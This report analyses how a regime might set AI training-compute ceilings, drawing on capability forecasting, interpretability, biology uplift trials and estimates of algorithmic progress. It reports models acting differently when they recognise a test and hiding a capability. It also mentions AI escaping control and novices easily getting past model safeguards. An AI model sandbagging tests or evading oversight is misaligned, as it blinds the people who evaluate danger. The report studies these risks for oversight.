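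Their solution is to fine-tune the smaller models, which means training them further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model begins to succeed at a smaller scale than an ordinary one, and the more examples it sees, the earlier this happens. Snell and colleagues measured the shift for different numbers of examples and fitted the curve

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Here D is the number of examples. E is the model's error in predicting text at the point where the ability appears, and this error falls as training compute rises. The values k, α and C come from the data. Following the curve back to the handful of examples in a normal prompt gives a prediction of when ordinary models will acquire the ability.

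They tried this on four tests, including school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions on many subjects, for which larger models had already shown at what scale the ability appears. The predictions were accurate on all four, in some cases using only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability emerged.

A factor of four is 0.6 orders of magnitude. The safety margin under the 1% rule was 3.5 orders of magnitude before any test, so this method would let a regime predict across about a sixth of that margin. It does produce the probability distribution a regime needs for the point where the ability appears. On two of the tests, Snell and colleagues describe a distribution with a sharp peak near the true value, followed by a moderately long tail.

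The method also requires examples of the task. Researchers have plenty of school mathematics problems to train on, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can collect examples of an attack that humans haven't discovered. The method is therefore most promising for dangers that experts already understand well, such as known kinds of security flaw.

### Looking inside the model

Evaluators who fine-tune a model still judge it by its answers. Interpretability researchers study the calculations that produce those answers, and their work could help check whether a test is valid. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would elsewhere. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this awareness alongside the question of whether test results hold outside the test. If the recognition leaves traces inside the model, researchers could use them to identify and discard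 clean results that they can't trust.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns that seemed to represent the model's awareness of being tested, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. The experiment tested behaviour, not capabilities, but it showed that a model judged only by its answers could seem better behaved than it was.

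The effect on the value of a test can be worked out for the earlier choice between two ceilings. Suppose 20% of models recognise the test, whether or not they are dangerous, and every dangerous model that does so hides its capability. If the test detects 90% of the other dangerous models, its overall sensitivity is 72%, too low to be worth anything to that regime. Now add an internal check that identifies four out of five models that recognise the test, so that the regime can ignore their results. Only 12% of dangerous models would still get a clean result that the regime trusts, and the expected payoff from raising the ceiling after such a result would be

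0.95 × 0.9 × 0.84 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.12 × 1,000 = 7.2 − 6 = 1.2

The test is now worth 1.2, even though the internal check doesn't measure any dangerous capability. If the check identified only three of five such models, the payoff would be −0.5 and the test would still be worth nothing.

Interpretability may also have different blind spots from behavioural tests. In the example where every test missed the same one in ten dangerous models, repeated testing could never reduce the chance of danger below 1.1%. An internal examination that caught half of those models would halve that limit, so it could be worth more than any number of further behavioural tests of the same kind.

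A more ambitious use would be to detect a capability forming before it affects the model's answers. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues did this for a very small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic used for hours on a clock. The model first memorised its training examples, and only much later did it suddenly begin to get new ones right. By examining its calculations, they found that the general method had been developing gradually for some time before the improvement. They tracked this development with quantities they called "progress measures".

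However, the researchers could define those measures only after working out how the finished model did the sums. To define similar measures for a dangerous capability, researchers might first need a model that had it. They would also need to understand a mechanism far more complicated than clock arithmetic. The study of attention patterns discussed earlier examined somewhat larger models, but none close to the size of a frontier model.

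Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that the field is unlikely to provide a highly reliable way to find deceptive AI. Its tools capture only part of what happens inside a model, and researchers who find nothing suspicious can't be sure they haven't missed something. The sensitivity of an internal examination is therefore unknown, like that of a behavioural test. Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth having as one safeguard among several. Shah and colleagues also give it a supporting role, as a technique that can strengthen other protections.

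The limits Barnett and Thiergart describe apply to measuring capabilities by observed behaviour, so interpretability might still provide some evidence. However, they write that researchers lack even theoretical approaches for determining whether a system is truly aligned. Seeing the model's workings more clearly wouldn't help much if nobody knew what to look for.

No published interpretability study appears to have estimated danger-onset compute. Snell and colleagues come closest to forecasting where an ability begins, but their method relies on behaviour and they tested it on harmless tasks. For now, interpretability can affect the calculation only by changing how much a regime trusts its other tests. To get a compute figure from it, researchers would have to track the same internal sign across models of several sizes, learn how strong it must be before a model can do the dangerous thing,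 and then check the relationship on larger models. A ceiling would stop them from training new ones, but they could start with the dozens of existing models above 10^24 FLOP.

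## What uplift studies have shown and how far they moved experts

Uplift studies compare what people can do using an AI model with what similar people can do using other resources, usually the internet. Capability tests score a model working alone, but many of the dangers that worry governments also require a person to understand the model's advice and carry it out.

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest laboratory study of this kind in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, where one of its senior authors works. Before the results were known, 77 forecasters predicted them, and most later reported how the results had changed their view of the danger. The trial is therefore the best available example of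 what a single study costs and how much it changes beliefs.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 participants. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the companies' usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. All worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They knew what they had to produce but received no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

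The main measure was success at all three "core" tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three. Active Site also published the success rates for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
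| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of the differences in the last five rows was statistically significant. The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and people with AI were ahead at 21 of them.

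Only nine people finished the core tasks, so chance could easily have decided which group did better. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Its success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The internet group's success rate was much lower than planned, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the number of successes for each failure) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

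The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they added afterwards. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

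### How the forecasters reacted

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Most respondents expected AI to help a great deal.

| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
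|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. A major outbreak meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

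Some of that fall may have had nothing to do with AI. The forecasters had also overestimated what novices could do with the internet alone, and they had reason to worry less about amateurs in general once they learned that laboratory work was harder than they had thought.

A different result would have moved the experts further. Parry and colleagues asked them for estimates under hypothetical repeats of the trial in which 5% of people succeeded without AI. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% also succeeded with AI, 0.7% if 25% did (a fivefold uplift), and 1.3% if half did.

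These shifts are small compared with the forecasters' disagreements. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Even among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the middle half ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of about 70. People who agree about how well novices do in a laboratory can evidently still disagree widely about the danger, presumably because they differ on questions that no trial of laboratory skill could settle, such as how many people would want to cause an epidemic.

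Opinions did converge in the second survey, but respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results. Seeing the group's answers can pull people towards the middle even if they learn nothing about the world, and the survey can't separate the two effects. A regime that treated all of this convergence as better knowledge of the danger would risk the overconfidence that did far more harm than excessive caution in the earlier example.

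### Larger gains on a computer

A trial of computer-based tasks found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices used AI models and others had only the internet. The study's main finding is that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

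That figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. On three of the four tests with scores from experts, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. AI improved scores on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a virology design task, for which Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper that described the method. Finding that paper may have been much of the help AI would otherwise have given.

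*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, compares the two trials and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Differences between the models can't explain much of this gap, because both trials used the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

One reason for the gap is that a right answer completes a computer-based task, but in the laboratory someone still has to carry out the work. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices couldn't tell when the advice was wrong or didn't know what to ask next. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Zhang's participants also had trouble using AI well, and models working alone often scored higher than they did. On LAB-Bench,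 a set of biology questions, the best model scored 61% by itself, while novices with AI scored 42%.

Bad advice from the models also mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the Active Site participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It concentrated on the DNA-assembly task, which begins with choosing which of 17 pieces of DNA to join, a step that needs no laboratory skill.

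Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 16% of the whole AI group.

If all 60 had chosen correctly and then done as well as those 29, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. This figure is optimistic because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift.

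Automation might remove some of the remaining difficulty. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, an OpenAI model wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. A novice with access to such a machine would need less manual skill but would still need plenty of other equipment and materials.

### From uplift to expected deaths

To use any of this in a decision, a regime has to know how much harm a given amount of uplift would cause. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model to make this conversion. Luca Righetti is also one of the trial's senior authors. The model covers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and multiplies six quantities:

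1. the number of people of a given type;
2. the share who could make the virus in a laboratory;
3. the share who would get through the practical obstacles, including the police;
4. the share who would try in a given year;
5. the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
6. the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimates these separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, for science and engineering graduates, and for everyone else. He then asks what would happen if AI crossed two thresholds. It would cross the first if a randomised trial found that AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and the second if AI helped people draw up attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory.

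With both thresholds crossed and no new safeguards, his estimate of the chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He puts the cost of the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. The 14,000 figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a median of 8,000.

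Studies of novices matter so much in this model because science graduates far outnumber laboratory biologists. Righetti assumes that crossing the thresholds would double the share of about 150,000 laboratory biologists who could make the virus, from 20% to 40%, adding 30,000 people. Among some 20 million science graduates, he assumes the share would rise from 1% to 11%, adding two million. He also assumes that any one biologist is more likely to try than any one graduate, but with AI the graduates would still make up most of the people both able and willing. That conclusion depends on guesses that a few people in every hundred million would be willing, which hardly any evidence can check.

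The Active Site trial couldn't quite rule out uplift as large as the 10 percentage points in Righetti's laboratory threshold. The top of its confidence interval is 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6%, or about 17%, a rise of nearly 11 points. Even a 10-point rise in that trial would not have proved that AI had crossed the threshold, because the trial's virus is, according to Active Site, generally considered simpler to build than influenza, and the participants did the steps as separate tasks with all the materials supplied.

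The 2025 survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* linked danger to AI test scores instead of trials. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median respondent thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the researchers found that existing models already had.

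Taken literally, this finding should have raised the experts' estimate considerably, yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed their own group that same year, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys used different people and slightly different questions, and the 1.5% estimate assumed more than one new ability. But the Active Site result is a reason to doubt that a high score on a troubleshooting test means a fivefold increase in danger, because models that outperformed virologists on such questions still gave novices wrong advice about which DNA to use.

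### What one trial is worth

The trial cost $1.9 million, which is tiny compared with the harms in Righetti's model. But a trial that only moves an estimate from 0.3% to 0.2% is worth nothing unless the new estimate changes a decision.

Suppose a regime has to decide whether to raise its ceiling enough to permit models as capable as those in the trial. The benefits and probabilities in this example are invented. Permitting the models brings benefits of $10 billion a year, but if they have crossed Righetti's thresholds, it also costs $100 billion a year, which is his figure. The regime thinks there is a 20% chance that they have, so it expects raising the ceiling to lose $10 billion a year on balance, and keeps the ceiling low.

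Now suppose it can first run a trial the size of Active Site's. A 10-point rise from 6.6% nearly triples the odds of success, so the trial's sensitivity to it is a little below 73%, say 70%. Suppose it gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance that the models are dangerous and the trial misses it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the chance that they are safe and the trial finds nothing is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Raising the ceiling after a clean result is then worth

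0.82 × $10 billion − 0.06 × $100 billion = $2.2 billion a year

which is more than a thousand times the cost of the trial.

But if the regime had started with a 30% chance of danger, the same calculation would give −$1.45 billion. The regime would keep the low ceiling whatever the trial found, so the trial would be worth nothing. The trial loses its value when the starting chance is above about 26%. A trial with a sensitivity of 90% would still be worth nearly $4 billion a year to the regime that started at 30%. By the standard approximation for comparing two success rates, such a trial would need about 170 people in each group, a little over twice as many as Active Site had. Trials cost so little compared with the decision they inform that the larger one would be worth paying for.

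In his post for METR, Righetti says money is less of an obstacle than people might assume. He puts the cost of two well-known sets of biology test questions at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and such tests soon become too easy for new models. Skilled staff are harder to find, and the trial needed four people for more than a year. He would like trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between.

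### Newer models and trained biologists

Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the data were already six months old, and by December the models they had tested were more than a year out of date. No one appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Parry's forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in such a repeat, with the middle half of their answers between 6% and 7.5%. They answered before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many failures had begun with bad advice that newer models no longer give, so their range may be too narrow.

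A more serious gap is that no published trial appears to have measured in a laboratory how much AI helps trained biologists. They can spot bad advice, ask better questions and do the physical work, so with AI they might reach a dangerous level of ability before novices do. Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

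The evidence on experts comes mainly from written plans. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, describes trials in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for dangerous biological work. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but no plan was judged fully workable. A year earlier, the company had found that Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled experts' scores on a written virus-reconstruction task. The Active Site trial is a reason not to assume that gains on written tasks carry over to the laboratory, although experts have fewer of the weaknesses that held the novices back.

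Some of the newest tests have no human participants. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three that OpenAI reported in November. In one, the model has to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. In another, it has to invent methods in computational biology, and in the third, it has to run a simulated laboratory procedure. These tests may reveal abilities that matter to experts, but they don't measure how much better anyone does with the model than without it.

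*Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a newsletter post about AI and biology, argues that missing a danger is far worse than raising a false alarm, and that critics who hold out for the most rigorous evidence rarely consider the downsides of waiting. The argument is strong when companies keep releasing models in the meantime. Under a low ceiling, however, waiting mainly delays the benefits of larger models, so a year spent on a good trial is easier to justify.

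### What a trial can say about a ceiling

Suppose the largest model in a trial took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the trial again has a sensitivity of 70% and finds nothing. With the earlier central estimate of 10^27 and a width of 1.5, the ceiling with a 1% risk rises from 10^23.5 to 10^24.0 FLOP, or about threefold.

That ceiling accounts for only one danger, novices making a virus, but the actual ceiling has to be low enough for every danger. If the regime still estimates that the risk of AI escaping human control requires a ceiling of 10^23.5, it can't raise the ceiling, however reassuring the trial is. MIRI set its ceiling mainly to prevent superintelligence, so a trial of novices in a laboratory gives it almost no reason to change the number.

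An alarming result might not lower the ceiling either, because governments have other ways to respond. In the 2025 survey, the experts' estimate fell from 1.5% back to 0.4% if companies adopted safeguards on their models and the law required suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Those measures would leave the models available for other work. But the model safeguards would have to be better than those of mid-2025, because about 90% of the people who used AI in Zhang's trial gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards.

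The Active Site trial also can't show how danger changes with training compute. Its participants switched freely between models from three companies, so the result reflects the models' combined effect rather than that of a model of any particular size. A trial designed to help set a ceiling would assign separate groups to models trained with different amounts of compute and compare how often each group succeeded. Righetti says adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place, but each group would have to be large enough to give a clear result.

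A ceiling would make such a trial easier to keep up to date, since developers would no longer release larger models every few months. The results could still become outdated as people learned to use the existing models better and built tools around them. Righetti's plan for regular trials assumes that a company can tighten the safeguards on a released model if a later trial finds a problem. A regime that raised its ceiling because of one trial could lower it again, but it couldn't recall a model people had already downloaded.

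## Turning a dangerous capability into a compute figure while algorithms improve

A capability test or trial shows what a particular model can do, but a ceiling has to be a number of operations. When testers find a danger, the compute used to train the model gives an upper limit on the compute at which that danger begins, but only for the methods of the time. Regulators have to lower that figure as algorithms and data improve.

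On a scale of orders of magnitude, the adjustment is

danger-onset compute after t years = danger-onset compute today − g × t

where g is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. If the required compute falls tenfold a year, g is 1, and if it falls threefold, g is about 0.5. Both terms on the right are uncertain. Published estimates of g run from about 0.3 to 1.8.

### Finding the right compute figure

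Even the starting figure can be wrong. When Epoch AI has to infer a model's training compute from its performance, the estimate isn't independent evidence of how performance depends on compute.

Some developers also use far more compute than they need. In a February 2026 guide to algorithmic progress for Epoch AI, Anson Ho notes that GPT-5, released only a month after Grok 4, performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. A regime that had found a danger only in Grok 4 would have set its upper limit about 0.7 orders of magnitude too high.

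It could reduce this error by estimating what the best developers achieve with a given amount of compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this using the scores of about 7,000 saved versions of models on six standard tests. They fitted a curve near the top of the scores at each level of compute, then checked it against later models. On four of the tests, the share of later models below the curve was within 2% of what they expected. In mathematics, later models kept scoring above the curve. A compute figure for one danger may therefore go out of date faster than a figure for another.

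A small model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model's training compute then leaves out the compute that went into the larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from, with 3% of the compute. MIRI's agreement would leave today's large models in use, so developers could keep distilling from them. But distillation mainly passes on capabilities that some model already has, so danger-onset compute might fall faster for helping novices make weapons than for superintelligence.

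Training after the main run and computation during use also cause error, because both can make a model more capable without changing the main run's compute figure.

### How fast the required compute falls

The best-known estimate dates from 2024, when Ho and different co-authors fitted a statistical model to 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell nearly threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which collects such estimates, gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time, which is a yearly fall of roughly two to six times. Ho's guide, which uses updated data, gives a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

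Estimates from late 2025 used newer models and broader measures of ability. Ho and colleagues used the capability scale they had built from 38 tests. They estimated how much compute alone adds to capability by comparing models within families that share the same methods but differ in size, then attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, with an interval from 2 to 50. However, their estimate of the effect of compute alone relied on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

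Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete. They also compared models within families, and estimated a rate of about 3.5 times a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI's Aaron Scher, who is also first author on MIRI's draft agreement, measures the fall in compute needed for a given capability more directly. For each level of capability, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and drew a line through them. The weighted average of the slopes was a 60-fold fall a year, and the median was 16-fold. Scher chose the weights himself, and some of the lines rest on only a few models. One line implies a fall of about 30,000 times a year, which Ho treats as an obvious outlier. For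 the following year, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in required compute | Interval | Fall over two years (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5–64 (95%) | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 to 3.5 times | 2–40 (95%) | 1.0–1.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 times | 2–50 (95%) | 1.6 |
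| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times | 2–50 (80%) | 2.0 |
| Scher's forecast for MIRI, 2025 | 20 times | 2–200 (80%) | 2.6 |
| Scher's measurements for 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | | 2.4–3.6 |

The intervals are wide partly because researchers have to work from the models companies have released. Some statistical methods also assume that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Ho acknowledges that Whitfill's criticism of this assumption is potentially devastating, since the true growth rate might be as low as a ninth of the rate Ho's own paper found. Developers tune their models to the standard tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

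Prices are a poor substitute for these measurements. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. But that is the cost of using a model rather than training one, and cheaper chips account for some of the fall.

### Gains that depend on scale

A single yearly rate implies that a better method helps small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to match its original performance. Most improvements individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by about a factor of eight. That total includes the switch from an older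 design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 8-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gave 352-fold. In total, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 estimate. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of the gain they found came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, two changes whose benefits depend on scale. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

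This is a long extrapolation. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and they ran no experiments on better data, which Ho thinks accounts for most of the progress. He points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than gains from scale do.

If much of the gain from better algorithms depends on scale, regulators who apply the frontier's rate of algorithmic progress to a low compute ceiling will overestimate how soon dangerous capabilities become possible under it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a method saves 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. He also argues that companies probably measure their progress every few months, so growth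 in compute would have little time to inflate their figures.

A ceiling could also slow the discovery of new methods. Gundlach and colleagues note that some improvements look modest, or even harmful, in small runs, so researchers who can't do large ones may never recognise them. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long-term limit on compute, researchers might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past rates of algorithmic progress may be a poor guide to how fast such research would go, because they come from a period when the largest developers had every reason to concentrate on large runs.

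### Research done with AI

Most of these estimates also describe a time when people did nearly all the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that this had changed at one leading company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal test scores, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

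The main measurement, a combined index of test scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR says the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

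For models to improve twice as fast with training compute growing no faster than before, the pace of algorithmic progress would have to more than double. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. Suppose a company's training compute grows 5-fold a year and better methods are worth another 3-fold. Together they improve its models as much as a 15-fold increase in compute would have with the old methods. At twice the pace, the yearly gain would be 15 × 15 = 225-fold. Compute would still supply a factor of 5, so better methods would have to supply a factor of 45. At 1.3 times the pace, they would have to supply a factor of about 7, and at 3 times the pace, nearly 700.

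This calculation assumes that the index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. It covers only one company's largest models, so it doesn't show that small runs are improving at the same rate. Even so, it shows why a forecast based on data from 2023 to 2025 could soon be too low.

Forecasters disagree about whether the acceleration will continue. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that by the end of 2027 AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff, unless someone deliberately slows progress. According to a July report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, the difficulty of dividing up and recombining work could hold back even millions of automated researchers. A training ceiling alone wouldn't determine whether the acceleration continues, because people could still use existing models to do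 research.

### How quickly a study goes out of date

In the earlier example with invented numbers, halving the width from 1.5 to 0.75 raised the best ceiling by 1.7 orders of magnitude. Scher's forecast suggests roughly how long that gain would last. His central figure of 20 times a year is 1.3 orders of magnitude, and his 80% interval, from 2 to 200, extends one order of magnitude on either side. In a bell curve, 80% of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation is 1/1.28, or about 0.78 orders of magnitude a year.

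If the true rate is steady but unknown, this error doubles over two years, to 1.56. It combines with the width of the original estimate:

width after two years, with the study = √(0.75² + 1.56²) = 1.7

width after two years, without it = √(1.5² + 1.56²) = 2.2

Meanwhile, the central estimate falls by 2.6 orders of magnitude, more than the 1.7 by which the study raised the ceiling. The table again assumes a central estimate of 10^27 FLOP today and a loss of 100 units.

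| Years after the study | Central estimate | Best ceiling with the study | Best ceiling without it | Value of the study (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^24.9 | 10^23.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10^25.7 | 10^22.8 | 10^21.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 10^24.4 | 10^20.1 | 10^19.2 | 1.1 |

After one year, the best ceiling is lower than it was before the study. The study still has value, because the ceiling would have to be even lower without it, but it loses almost half that value in two years. By comparison, the Pacific fisheries rule widens the uncertainty range around an old estimate by only 7.5% of its original width each year.

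If a regime left its ceiling at 10^24.9, the chance that danger begins below that level would rise from 0.24% to about 23% after one year and 61% after two, far more risk than the regime had agreed to.

These results depend heavily on the assumed rate. If the required compute fell only threefold a year, the decline would take about three and a half years to offset the 1.7 orders of magnitude, but at 60-fold it would take less than one. If progress varied independently from year to year, the errors would partly cancel out, and the width after two years would be 1.3 instead of 1.7.

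Clean test results also become outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose testers could be certain that a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP was harmless. If algorithms became 20 times as efficient each year, a developer could match that model two years later with 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. Regulators could then rely on the old result only for runs up to that size, which is barely above MIRI's ceiling.

### What limits on research would change

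In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers algorithmic progress one of the causes that are almost impossible to reverse, presumably because nobody can make researchers forget a better method. As the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, governments have to lower the ceiling, and to find and monitor smaller groups of chips. If one consumer graphics chip were enough, limits on compute would probably stop working.

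The sixteen H100 chips in the earlier example could do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If training a model with a dangerous capability took 10^27 FLOP today, and better algorithms cut that requirement 20-fold each year, it would fall to what those chips can do in a year in about two and a half years. If the requirement fell threefold each year, it would take about seven years.

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. MIRI's agreement includes such restrictions, and he would ideally limit them to work that makes AI more capable in general. Inspectors could track researchers and regularly interview them about their work. He believes few people can advance the frontier, so a government would have trouble recruiting them for a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers could move to countries that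 refuse inspections, and states might not open their classified programmes to rivals. Rules for researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research.

Limiting compute might slow algorithmic progress even without such rules. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, experiments are the bottleneck, so halving the growth of research compute eventually halves the rate of progress. The model assumes that automated researchers could not keep up the pace without more compute.

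Effective limits would keep evidence useful for much longer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they cut algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude. Two years after the study, the best ceiling would be 10^24.3 instead of 10^20.1, and the study would still be worth 1.9 units.

But the regime would have to be confident that the limits were working. If there were a 10% chance that they had failed and progress had continued at Scher's rate, the best ceiling would be only 10^22.2. Secret research creates the same problem as the rival estimate in the earlier example, because a small probability in the lower tail can determine the ceiling.

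### Measuring the rate itself

Research on the rate of progress can be valuable even if it doesn't show where danger begins today. Suppose a regime is setting a ceiling for two years from now, and better measurement reduces the uncertainty about the rate from 0.78 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. Even without a study of danger-onset compute, the width after two years would be 1.6 instead of 2.2. In the same example, this would be worth 1.4 units, compared with 1.1 for the study that halves today's width. Doing both would be worth 3.1, more than their sum, because a precise starting figure is more useful when the regime knows how to update it.

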